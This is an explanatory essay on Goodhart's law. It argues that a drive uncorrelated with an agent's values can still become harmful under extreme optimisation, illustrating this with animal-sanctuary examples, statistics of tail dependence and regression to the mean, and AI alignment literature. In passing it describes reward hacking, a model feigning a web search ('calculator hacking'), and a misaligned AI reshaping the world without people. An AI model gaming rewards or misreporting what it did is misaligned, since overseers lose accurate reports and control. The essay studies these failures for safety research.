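# When a drive that looks unrelated to an agent's values becomes harmful under optimisation

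## The mistaken inference, and the terms needed to examine it

A drive is anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and the agent may be a person, a company or an AI system. A drive can show no relation to good outcomes in ordinary situations and still ruin them once the agent seeks out the situation that satisfies the drive to an extreme degree. So it is a mistake to infer, as people often do, that a drive unrelated to what matters will at worst make an agent waste some effort.

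Economists and computer scientists discuss this kind of error under the name Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Most work on the law concerns proxies, which are scores that people optimise in place of the thing they want. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. Unrelated drives share much of their mathematics with proxies, although they look like a milder case because nobody mistakes them for measures of anything good. One can write any proxy as the true value plus an error, and an agent that pushes the proxy up tends to push the error up too, much as if it had a drive towards the error.

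### Why the inference is attractive, and what hangs on it

Hobbies are poor evidence about an agent with a single-minded drive and a great deal of power, even though everyday experience with them supports the inference. Unrelated hobbies rarely ruin anyone, and a nurse who collects stamps is no worse a nurse for it. But this is largely because of the hobbyists' other desires and limited power, not because the hobbies are unrelated to anything important. Hobbyists also want things like sleep and the company of friends, and they put the hobby down for the sake of them. They also have few options for pursuing the hobby on a harmful scale. A stamp collector, for example, cannot make a country's paper mills switch to producing stamps.

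Such agents are the subject of a debate about whether an AI system with slightly wrong values would be dangerous. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. Training might give it a preference for moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, for approving looks from the owner, or for bright colours. Most likely it would have a jumble of such preferences. Each fits the training because each results in a red barn.

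Yudkowsky and Soares summarise their book's argument in two steps. They first claim that an AI's preferences will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended, and then that these small differences are enough for the AI to prefer a world without people. A reader can accept the first claim but resist the second by inferring that a liking for smooth arm movements, for example, is harmless because it has no bearing on human welfare.

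In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the worry about strange, inhuman drives seriously but denies that an AI's motives must be exactly right for it to be safe. The inference about unrelated drives is one part of the larger dispute over whether human values are that fragile, and it is precise enough to check.

### Drive, values and the typical distribution

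Checking the inference requires numbers. A state is a complete description of how things stand, such as everything that happens at a workplace in one week. Each state has two numbers. D measures how well the state satisfies the drive, and V measures how good the state is by the standard that matters. Economists and philosophers call V a utility function, but it need not measure anyone's pleasure or profit. Neth points out that such a function can represent moral, aesthetic or prudential value, and that we can reason about it without being able to write it down.

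Suppose the manager of an animal sanctuary assigns 100 staff hours each week and has a drive to keep records, such as feeding logs and weight charts. Let D be the hours spent on record-keeping and V the hours spent caring for the animals. Assume for simplicity that only the animals' welfare matters, that it rises with hours of care, and that the records are worth nothing in themselves. In ordinary weeks, D ranges from 0 to 10 with an average of 5, and V ranges from 40 to 60 with an average of 50. The two vary independently. The remaining time, at least 30 hours, is slack, which includes tea breaks, tidying and waiting for the vet.

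The typical distribution, P, describes how often each kind of these ordinary weeks occurs. Any claim that D and V are related or unrelated is a claim about some distribution like this, though people tend not to say which one.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the distribution P explicit in its account of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score while failing at the task its designers had in mind. P consists of the situations and actions that arise under a "base policy", some baseline way of behaving, weighted by how often they arise. In one example, a small number of autonomous cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The designer rewards high average speed, although the real aim is to cut total commuting time. This proxy is sensible under typical human driving, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But Laidlaw and colleagues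 stress that in situations the base policy rarely or never produces, the two scores may differ by any amount with little effect on the correlation under P. An AI system's training data are also a typical distribution, as with the barn-painter, whose makers saw what it did around barns.

### Correlation and independence

Correlation summarises how two numbers move together across P. To work it out for the sanctuary, take each week's distance from the average on both counts and multiply the two distances. A week with 8 hours of records and 55 of care is 3 above average for records and 5 above for care, which gives +15. A week with 8 hours of records and 45 of care gives −15. The average of all these products is the covariance:

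Cov(D, V) = E[(D − E[D]) × (V − E[V])]

where E stands for the average over P, also known as the expected value. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of D and V, which measure how widely each of them varies, turns it into a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. D and V are uncorrelated when the covariance is zero. The pluses and minuses then cancel, and no straight-line relation shows on average.

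Independence is a stronger condition. D and V are independent when knowing the level of D, whatever it is, doesn't change the probabilities of V. Someone who learns that the sanctuary spent 9.5 hours on record-keeping last week should still expect 50 hours of care, and should give the same odds as before to a bad week with fewer than 45 hours. The same holds if the sanctuary kept no records that week.

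### Selection and search

A state with a high D can come about in two ways, and much of the inference's appeal comes from treating them as one.

Selection means drawing states from P and keeping those that score highest. For example, an inspector might search ten years of the sanctuary's timesheets for the week with the most record-keeping, which is the best of about 520 draws. With more years to search, the top week would get closer to 10 hours of record-keeping but never exceed 10, because no ordinary week does. The number of draws is one measure of optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process favours high scores.

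Theorists often model optimisation this way. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) look only at cases where the score exceeds a threshold, and then let the threshold rise. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* likewise treats optimisation as selecting for high values of the sum of a goal and an independent error. This approach is useful because it requires no account of how the optimiser works, but it is limited to states that come from the original distribution.

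Search means looking for the best-scoring state among all reachable states, which are the states the agent could bring about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the basic form of most optimisation as a space of options, a function that scores each option, and the choice of an option that scores highest. How often an option occurs in ordinary life plays no part in the choice. A manager who searches draws up a rota rather than waiting for a week heavy in records, and can include 100 hours of record-keeping even if no week in the sanctuary's history looked anything like that.

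A search can lead to a terrible outcome even if the searcher has no ill will. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* illustrates this with a genie who grants wishes. The genie looks for outcomes that score very high on the wish as worded. It has no interest in spoiling the wish, but at very high scores the wording is unusually likely to differ from what the wisher meant. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world sets up a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent may propose plans that look like ordinary ways to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it.

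Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same distinction when they discuss AI systems that behave well today. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement, they argue that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about how a system will behave once it is smarter and has far more options. People would flourish after such a system reshaped the world only if flourishing people were part of the outcome it most prefers among those it can reach. That outcome is the result of a search, and no number of typical cases can establish that it includes flourishing people without a further assumption about the unobserved cases.

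### Four claims in one

The words "unrelated" and "at worst waste some effort" can now stand for several different things. People who draw the inference run together four claims:

1. D and V are uncorrelated under P.
2. D and V are independent under P.
3. Selecting hard on D from P leaves the expected V unchanged.
4. Searching all reachable states for the highest D leaves V no worse than it is now.

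The evidence usually shows zero correlation between the drive and the agent's values, but reassuring anyone about a powerful agent requires the claim about search.

That claim compares the result of the search with the present state of affairs, and the comparison matters. Nobody who draws the inference expects the drive to do any good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, mark the relevant line for proxies: under the weak form of the law, over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, and under the strong form it is harmful. Wasted effort falls on the weak side. Laidlaw and colleagues make "harmful" exact by using the base policy as the yardstick, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their condition as a single inequality. A proxy is hackable if

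J(π*) < J(π_ref)

where J is the expected true reward, π* is the policy that is best by the proxy's lights, and π_ref is the reference policy, the way of behaving that was there before. Their definition covers only proxies with a positive correlation to the true reward, so a wholly unrelated drive falls outside it, but the yardstick carries over. For the sanctuary it is an ordinary week, with about 50 hours of care.

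By this kind of measure, whether an agent has done damage can depend on where it starts. Neth gives an example where value is the sum of happiness and beauty, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and an agent maximises happiness alone. The agent ends with no beauty and a total value of about 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 units of each, a total of 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4. This agent could leave the world worse than it found it even though it was pursuing half of what matters, and the sanctuary's records are not even a part of what matters.

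D and V can be uncorrelated without being independent. Covariance is a single average, so a nonlinear relation can average out to zero while D still carries a good deal of information about V, possibly at the high levels that an optimiser favours. A correlation of zero in a few years of timesheets does not rule this out.

Independence does give the claim about selection. In symbols,

E[V | D > d] = E[V]

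for every threshold d that some states in P exceed: the average of V among the states with a high D is the same as the average of V among all of them. The inspector who pulls out the week with the most records should expect to find 50 hours of care in it. This is the sound part of the inference. It holds for selection on D alone; where someone selects on a mixture of V and D, regression to the mean sets in, and V tends to fall short of what the combined score suggests.

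It also needs real independence, which theorists have often assumed for convenience. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that earlier formal treatments of Goodhart's law assumed the goal and the error were independent. They drop this assumption and construct a case in which the two are linked and selecting harder on the proxy drives the expected value of the goal down to its minimum.

The claim about selection does not imply the claim about search. Independence under P describes only the states in P, and the reachable state with the highest D may lie far outside P. At the sanctuary, that state is the week in which all 100 hours go to record-keeping and none are left for the animals. A positive correlation would not have helped either. The traffic designer has one, but it also describes only typical driving.

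This kind of failure is usually called extremal Goodhart. Carlsmith's earlier essay *An even deeper atheism* sketches its general form. On this account, two standards of value may agree within a restricted space of options, but extreme optimisation covers a much larger space. If the standards stop agreeing there, the best state by one standard is worth no more by the other than a random state in that larger space. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, and adds that anyone who relies on it still has to explain when and why the standards stop agreeing.

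## First check: what a correlation of zero does and does not rule out

Covariance has an equivalent form that is easier to set beside independence:

Cov(D, V) = E[DV] − E[D] × E[V]

So D and V are uncorrelated when E[DV] equals E[D] × E[V]. Independence asks for much more. For every pair of levels d and v,

Pr(D ≤ d and V ≤ v) = Pr(D ≤ d) × Pr(V ≤ v)

where Pr stands for probability under P. If this holds, then E[g(D) × h(V)] = E[g(D)] × E[h(V)] for all functions g and h whose averages exist. Zero covariance is a single one of these equations, the one in which g and h leave D and V as they are. It can hold while the equation for D², say, fails.

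A second animal sanctuary shows how. In a third of its weeks the staff keep no records, in a third they spend 5 hours on them, and in a third they spend 10. Without records, they lose time working out which animals a colleague has already fed, and they manage 45 hours of care. With 5 hours of records they manage 54. With 10 they manage only 45 again, because the paperwork takes time away from care. The averages are 5 hours of records and 48 of care, so the three products of distances from the average are (−5) × (−3) = 15, 0 × 6 = 0 and 5 × (−3) = −15. These sum to zero, so the correlation is exactly zero, even though you can work out the hours of care in any week exactly from the hours spent on records.

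Econometricians often use a condition between zero correlation and full independence, called mean independence: E[V | D = d] = E[V] for every level d. The claim about selection needs only this condition, because the average of V is then the same at every level of D, including the high ones. The second sanctuary fails this condition too. An inspector who picks the weeks with the most records will find 45 hours of care in them, 3 below the average.

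People treat "uncorrelated" as if it meant "independent" partly because jointly normal quantities that are uncorrelated are also independent. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2010) describes linear correlation as a natural measure of dependence for risks that follow a multivariate normal distribution or, more generally, an elliptical one. But D and V can each look normal on their own without being jointly normal.

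### A parabola with zero correlation

Let D follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let

V = −0.1 × (D² − 1) + ε

where ε is standard normal noise, independent of D. V is best on average when D is 0 and gets worse in both directions. The calculation needs four facts about a standard normal D: E[D] = 0, E[D²] = 1, E[D³] = 0 and E[D⁴] = 3.

The average of V is −0.1 × (1 − 1) + 0 = 0, so the covariance is just E[DV]:

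Cov(D, V) = −0.1 × (E[D³] − E[D]) + E[Dε] = −0.1 × (0 − 0) + 0 = 0

On the left half of the curve V rises with D, on the right half it falls, and the two halves cancel exactly.

D also accounts for very little of the variation in V. The variance of the parabola term is 0.01 × (E[D⁴] − E[D²]²) = 0.01 × (3 − 1) = 0.02, and the noise adds 1. D therefore explains 0.02/1.02, or about 2%, of the variance of V. At high levels of D the picture is very different:

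| Level of D | Expected V | How often D is at least this high under P | Expected number of such cases in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.3 | 1 in 44 | 228 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 1 in 741 | 13 |
| 5 | −2.4 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.003 |
| 10 | −9.9 | about 1 in 10²³ | effectively 0 |

At D = 10, for example, the formula gives an expected V of −0.1 × (100 − 1) = −9.9. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 at every level of D, so V could reach its overall average there only if the noise were almost ten standard deviations above its mean.

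Now suppose an agent can set D anywhere from 3 to 10 with equal ease, so that D is uniform over that range. Its mean is 6.5 and its variance is 7²/12 = 4.083. For a uniform distribution the covariance of D with D² is twice the mean times the variance, 13 × 4.083 = 53.08, so

Cov(D, V) = −0.1 × 53.08 = −5.308

The variance of D² over this range is 703.4. The parabola term therefore has a variance of 7.034, and with the noise V has a variance of 8.034. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

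−5.308 / (2.021 × 2.834) ≈ −0.93

The drive that had no correlation with V in ordinary states is now very nearly a measure of how bad things are.

Selection from P does harm in this example, though less than search does. The average V is about −0.5 among states with D above 2 and about −1.0 among states with D above 3. An agent that can choose D = 10 gets a V of −9.9.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this failure "model insufficiency" and treat it as one of two forms of extremal Goodhart. An analyst fits a simple curve, such as a straight line, because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. Selection then pushes the system into a region where those terms are large. In the parabola, the neglected term is the D² term.

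A careful analyst could catch this particular case. The correlation of V with D² is −0.14, and a few hundred observations are usually enough to distinguish that from zero. A scatter plot with a fitted curve could also show the relationship, if there are enough points. So could measures such as distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. But more data won't make the ordinary correlation between V and D show it, because the estimate converges on zero as the sample grows.

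Better measures do not help with the other form that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, a "change in regime", where the relation itself changes in the extreme region. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. The relation between measured wind speed and damage could hold exactly on every ordinary day but fail in every hurricane. We can change the parabola example to match by making V pure noise when D is below 5 and having it fall steeply when D is above 5. Under P, D passes 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. A sample of 10,000 would therefore almost certainly look like a sample from two independent quantities, and no statistic computed from it could reveal the dependence.

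### A correlation belongs to a distribution

In the parabola example, the correlation was 0 for one distribution of D and −0.93 for another, and it would be +0.93 if D ranged evenly from −10 to −3. The same rule connects D to V in all three cases.

The distribution can also change without anyone changing D. Manheim and Garrabrant give a case with two parties. A regulator selects states by a metric that equals the regulator's goal plus some unrelated quantity X. Another agent has a goal G and selects by a metric equal to G × X. If X is negative as often as it is positive and averages zero, the agent's metric has no correlation with G over all states, because the two rise together where X is positive and move in opposite directions where X is negative. But the regulator keeps only states with a high score, and X is positive in most of those, so the agent's metric and goal are positively correlated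 among the states that remain. A correlation of zero measured before the regulator acted would no longer hold.

Estimates of rare misbehaviour in language models also depend on the distribution of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model produces a severe response, such as an extremely long one. They treat this probability as a property of the model together with a specified distribution of prompts. When they changed the auxiliary model that generates the prompts, the estimates for the same model changed substantially. They present their figures as controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as the rates users would encounter.

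Even a distribution drawn from real use can be the wrong one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between people and earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were fairly close to the rates observed after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They also caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to step changes in a model's abilities, the kind of change that matters most for a powerful agent with an unusual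 drive.

### How many cases would be enough

Even when the correlation is measured over the right distribution, it can be close to zero because harmful states are rare. Suppose D and V are independent standard normals except that, with probability one in a million, the state is a disaster with D = 10 and V = −100. The disasters contribute 0.000001 × 10 × (−100) = −0.001 to the covariance, so the correlation is about −0.001, which hardly anyone would distinguish from zero. Yet practically every state with D near 10 is a disaster.

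If each observation has a probability p of being a disaster, the chance of seeing none in n independent observations is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, an investigator with 10,000 observations has about a 99% chance of seeing no disasters, and would need about 3 million observations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The same formula, run backwards, gives the most that a clean record can establish. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* sets it out for medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. One sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to the accepted risk of error, α, and solves for the upper limit:

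p = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05, this is about 3/n, which doctors know as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a paper reports a complication rate of zero. They gave it for samples of more than 30. Ten thousand observations without a disaster are compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate in the example.

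This figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety practice, notes that using the rule to assign frequencies can make some side effects look more common than they are. The guide also notes that the rule applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. The limit is higher for a subgroup because the sample is smaller. For a drive, the subgroup that matters is the states where D is high. Of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, only about 13 have D above 3. If all 13 turn out fine, the exact formula still allows a disaster rate of up to 21% among such states.

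AI developers work with much bigger samples, but these can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 sampled conversations for new kinds of misalignment, and assumed that their audit would reliably notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. To have at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds, they needed each kind to occur in at least 0.00286% of conversations, or an expected 20 cases. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the method's practical limit at behaviours that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed models process billions of queries a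 day. At a billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million queries would happen about a hundred times daily.

Some methods can provide information about states rarer than any in the sample. Jones and colleagues put the same query to a model many times and record the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour, so even a query with mostly harmless answers gets a graded score. They then fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In their tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also tried fitting a curve to the whole sample, so that typical queries determined the forecast for extreme ones. When forecasting the single riskiest query, this method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% when they used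 only the top scores.

Eshra and colleagues instead estimate the probability of extreme responses in stages. They keep the prompts that produced the most severe responses, generate variations that produce responses at least as severe, raise the severity threshold, and repeat. They then multiply the shares of prompts that pass each stage to get the probability of a response above the final threshold. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event, without the millions of trials that direct sampling would take.

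These methods weaken the claim that data can never show what happens at the extreme. But both need a measure of how close an ordinary case comes to the bad outcome, and Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. The methods work when the extreme continues a trend already visible in the data, so they can't predict an abrupt change in a drive's effects at a level nobody has observed.

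### Joint extremes

Two pairs of quantities can have the same correlation but differ greatly in how often their extremes coincide. Risk managers care about this because an insurer can survive heavy losses in one line of business more easily than in several at once. For a drive, the dangerous combination is a very high D with a very low V.

Suppose we draw two independent standard normal numbers, D and V, and multiply both by the same random factor, which is usually close to 1 but occasionally large. The correlation stays at zero, because the factor does not affect whether D and V have the same sign. But a very high D now suggests that the factor was large, which makes an extreme V more likely too. With one standard choice of factor, D and V jointly follow a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. About 8% of the states in the top thousandth for D are then in the worst thousandth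 for V, compared with 0.1% if D and V were independent.

Tail dependence is the name for what remains of this effect as the cut-off becomes ever more extreme. Its coefficient, for the combination of high D and low V, is the limit of

Pr(V is in its lowest fraction q | D is in its highest fraction q)

as q shrinks towards zero. In the example with the shared factor the limit is about 7.6%. For independent quantities it is zero, and for jointly normal ones it is zero even if they are strongly correlated, short of a perfect correlation. A single correlation coefficient therefore leaves the coefficient of tail dependence undetermined.

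In this example, when D is very high, V is as likely to be in its best thousandth as in its worst. V is mean-independent of D, so selecting on D would leave the average V unchanged, but it would raise the chance of both a catastrophe and a windfall. Whether that is harmful depends on whether V already gives catastrophes the weight they deserve. Under other distributions, a high D goes with a very low V much more often than with a very high one, and selecting on D can then lower the average too.

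Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann represent dependence with copulas, functions that describe how the ranks of two quantities are related, regardless of how each quantity is distributed. This separates tail dependence from the heaviness of each tail, which the third check covers. *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas* (2010), a paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, applies several copulas to actual risk data and reports that the more conservative models often fit best. It recommends asymmetric copulas for extremes that occur together. That evidence concerns insurers' risks, and drives and values may not behave the same way. Whether they do depends on what links them in extreme states, such as competition for the same resources, which the fourth check covers.

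### What to ask of a report that two things are unrelated

What a correlation of zero rules out depends on which states someone examined, what measure they used, and how many cases they had near the extreme. For the first sanctuary, the states are ten years of ordinary weeks, in which records and care really were independent, so the measure could be as strict as anyone likes. If none of those 520 weeks was a disaster, the rule of three puts the rate of disasters among ordinary weeks at no more than about 0.6%. But none of those weeks had more than 10 hours of record-keeping, so that bound does not apply to a week with 100.

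## Second check: what selection does to a drive that really is independent

Suppose a drive passes the first check, so that D and V are independent across all the states the agent chooses from, including those with extreme D. An agent that picks a state purely for its D should then expect that state's V to equal the average across all those states. Whether that is harmless depends on how the average compares with the present V.

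### Regression to the mean

Zero is one point on a scale of possible correlations, and the result for independent quantities is easiest to understand as part of that scale. Measure D and V in standard units, which count standard deviations above or below the average. If D and V are jointly normal with correlation r, we can write V as

V = rD + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is standard normal noise, independent of D. The first term gives V its correlation with D, and the factor in front of Z keeps the variance of V at r² + (1 − r²) = 1. Learning that D = d reveals nothing about Z, which still averages zero, so

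E[V | D = d] = rd

Unless the correlation is perfect, r lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the expected V is closer to its average than d is to its own. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the 1880s for human height. When parents were 3 inches taller than average, their children were only about 2 inches taller. This happens because very tall parents usually owe some of their height to influences that they do not pass on.

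The formula also gives the expected V when an agent draws several states from P and keeps the one with the highest D:

| States drawn | Expected highest D | Expected V if r = 0.5 | Expected V if r = 0 | Expected V if r = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0 | −0.49 |

At r = 0 the expected V stays at its average however hard the agent selects. The last column matters because real correlations are rarely exactly zero. If D and V are jointly normal, a slight negative correlation does only slight harm, and drawing a thousand times as many states adds little to that harm. The parabola in the first check did much more harm because D and V were not jointly normal there.

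### The average of which states?

An expected V of 0 in standard units corresponds to an average state, which may be disastrous. If the present state is 4 standard deviations better than average and an agent moves to a state chosen only for its D, V falls by 4 standard deviations on average. The new state has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of being at least as good as the old one.

Present states are often much better than average because people have worked to improve them. A state 4 standard deviations above the average is about as good as the best of 20,000 random draws. An agent that starts again and selects for D throws away the earlier selection for V. Picking a state at random would lose just as much V, so the high D does not cause the loss.

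So the verdict depends on which states we average over. Suppose the manager of the first animal sanctuary has a different drive, which is for work to take place in the east wing. Staff can do every job equally well in either wing, so D, the number of hours worked in the east wing, is independent of V, the hours of care. The manager could satisfy this drive in at least three ways:

- The manager looks through ordinary rotas and picks the one with the most work in the east wing. Ordinary rotas average 50 hours of care, so the expected loss is zero.
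- The manager draws rotas from all the possible ones, including absurd ones, and keeps the one with the most work in the east wing. If each of the 100 staff hours could go to any of 20 tasks, and only one of these is care, the average rota has 5 hours of care. The expected loss is 45 hours.
- The manager takes this week's rota and moves every job to the east wing. Care stays exactly as it was.

The third way resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which someone sets a measure directly without affecting anything else. For example, a teacher can write in higher grades without changing what the pupils have learned.

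The figure of 5 hours is somewhat arbitrary, because we can count how often ordinary weeks occur but not how often each of "all possible rotas" does. If the list had 200 tasks instead of 20, the average would be half an hour. But any list of more than two equally likely tasks gives an average below the present 50 hours.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls it catastrophic when hard selection on a flawed score leaves V no better than average. One commenter objected to this baseline, saying that an average result only returns everyone to where they started, and that an AI company might take the theorems as proof that the worst case does no harm. One of the essay's authors replied that the commenter was picturing the average as random behaviour by an agent too weak to do much damage. For a language model, the average is the model before any alignment training, so an average result means that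 the training achieved nothing. For a far more capable system, the author suggested, an average result might be more like putting the whole world irreversibly into a random state.

The answer to this dispute depends on how the agent brings about a high D. Theorems about selection can't settle it, because they take the distribution as given. An agent that can only make small changes to the present state will probably leave most of V intact, but one that rebuilds everything from scratch and gives V no weight has no reason to preserve what people built up.

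### Agents that care about both

Many agents with an odd drive also care about V. Suppose an agent ranks states by V + kD, where k is the weight it gives the drive. With k = 1, a standard deviation of D counts as much as a standard deviation of V, and with k = 3 it counts three times as much. The formula also covers selection on a proxy, where kD is the proxy's error.

Because V has a variance of 1 and D is independent of it, the covariance of V with V + kD is 1. The standard deviation of V + kD is √(1 + k²). The correlation between V and the score is therefore 1/√(1 + k²), and regression to the mean gives

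E[V | score is s standard deviations above its average] = s / √(1 + k²)

A score that only one state in a million reaches is 4.75 standard deviations above the average score. For a state exactly at that mark:

| Weight k | Expected D | Expected V | Change from a present state with V = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.75 | +0.75 |
| 1 | 3.36 | 3.36 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 4.51 | 1.50 | −2.50 |
| 10 | 4.73 | 0.47 | −3.53 |

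All four agents do better than average, but only the one without the drive improves on the present state. The agent with k = 1 cares about V as much as D, and it still makes things worse. It would choose to make the move because, if D is average at present, it scores the present state at 4 and the new one at about 6.72.

More optimisation pressure helps in this example. With k = 1, the expected V returns to 4 once the agent selects a state whose score only about one in 130 million states reach. With k = 3, the agent would need a state as rare as about one in 2 × 10³⁶, which no process that draws states at random could find. For normal distributions, the expected V still rises without limit as selection gets stricter, whatever the weight.

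*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for language models trained on human feedback. Developers usually penalise such a model for departing too far from the original one. If the errors in the reward have light tails, relaxing the penalty allows arbitrarily high true utility. Heavy-tailed errors change this result, as explained under the third check.

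### Why V cannot fall below its average

The expected V stays above its average in all these examples. As long as D and V are independent and V has an average, selecting states with a high V + kD never pushes the expected V below that average, whether or not the two distributions are normal.

Suppose k is positive and the agent keeps every state with V + kD ≥ t. A state with V = v passes if D is at least (t − v)/k, so its chance of passing is

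p(v) = Pr(D ≥ (t − v)/k)

A higher v lowers the threshold that D must reach. Because D is independent of V, its distribution is the same at every v, so lowering the threshold never reduces the chance of passing.

The average V among the states that pass weights each state by its chance of passing:

E[V | pass] = E[V × p(V)] / E[p(V)]

Subtracting E[V] from both sides gives

E[V | pass] − E[V] = Cov(V, p(V)) / E[p(V)]

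The denominator is a probability and is positive as long as some states pass. It remains to show that the covariance is not negative. Draw two states independently and call their values V and V′. The product

(V − V′) × (p(V) − p(V′))

is never negative, because the state with the higher V has at least as high a chance of passing. The average of this product is exactly twice Cov(V, p(V)), so the covariance cannot be negative either. This completes the proof.

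The same argument works when the agent draws n states and keeps the one with the highest score, because a state's chance of being kept rises with its V. Heavy tails can shrink the advantage over the average towards zero, but they can't make it negative. Replying to a reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of its authors similarly wrote that utility cannot end up below its average of zero while utility and error are independent.

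The proof fails without independence, even if D and V are uncorrelated. This example adapts one from the comments on the same essay. V is standard normal. D is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is between −2 and −1, and zero otherwise. D averages zero at every level of V, so the correlation is zero. But a very high V + D is much more likely to come from a large D than from a large V, and D can be large only when V is in that range. As the threshold on V + D rises, the expected V of the states that pass approaches −1, which is one standard deviation below average.

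### Berkson's effect

Selecting on V + D also creates a correlation between V and D. This is Berkson's effect, which Joseph Berkson described in 1946 using hospital patients. Two diseases that are unrelated in the general population can look negatively related in a hospital, because a patient without the first disease must have been admitted for some other reason, which may be the second disease.

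If D and V are independent standard normals, their sum S = D + V and their difference T = D − V are also independent of each other. Among any set of states chosen by S alone, the correlation between D and V is

(Var(S) − Var(T)) / (Var(S) + Var(T))

Over all states both variances are 2 and the correlation is zero. A threshold on the sum squeezes the variance of S and leaves the variance of T at 2, so the correlation becomes negative:

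| Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean of the sum | Share of states that pass | Correlation of D and V among them | Average V among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | −0.47 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | −0.79 | 1.68 |
| 4 | about 1 in 32,000 | −0.91 | 2.99 |

The correlation approaches −1 while the average V keeps rising. The correlation is negative because a state with a low D needs a very high V to become a finalist. Someone who looked only at the finalists would see that states with a high D tend to have a low V, and might wrongly conclude that the drive had started to damage V.

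At a threshold of 2, D and V must sum to at least 2.83. Finalists with D = 1 need a V of at least 1.83, and their V averages 2.22. Those with D = 3 need only −0.17, and their V averages 0.69. At D = 5 the average is 0.04. All three averages are above zero, as the proof requires.

The negative correlation does matter if someone selects a second time. If one person draws up a shortlist by V + D and another picks the finalist with the highest D, the second choice lowers the expected V compared with a random pick from the shortlist, but not below the average of the original states.

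### The optimiser's curse

The same selection effect appears in decision theory. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, so that its error averages zero, the chosen option should on average turn out worse than its estimate. The error acts like an independent drive with k = 1, because picking the highest estimate favours both high true values and large positive errors.

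Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, explains that expected regret is zero for an option fixed in advance but positive for one selected because its estimate was the highest.

In the simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a standard normal error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so choosing that option leads to an expected disappointment of 0.85. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

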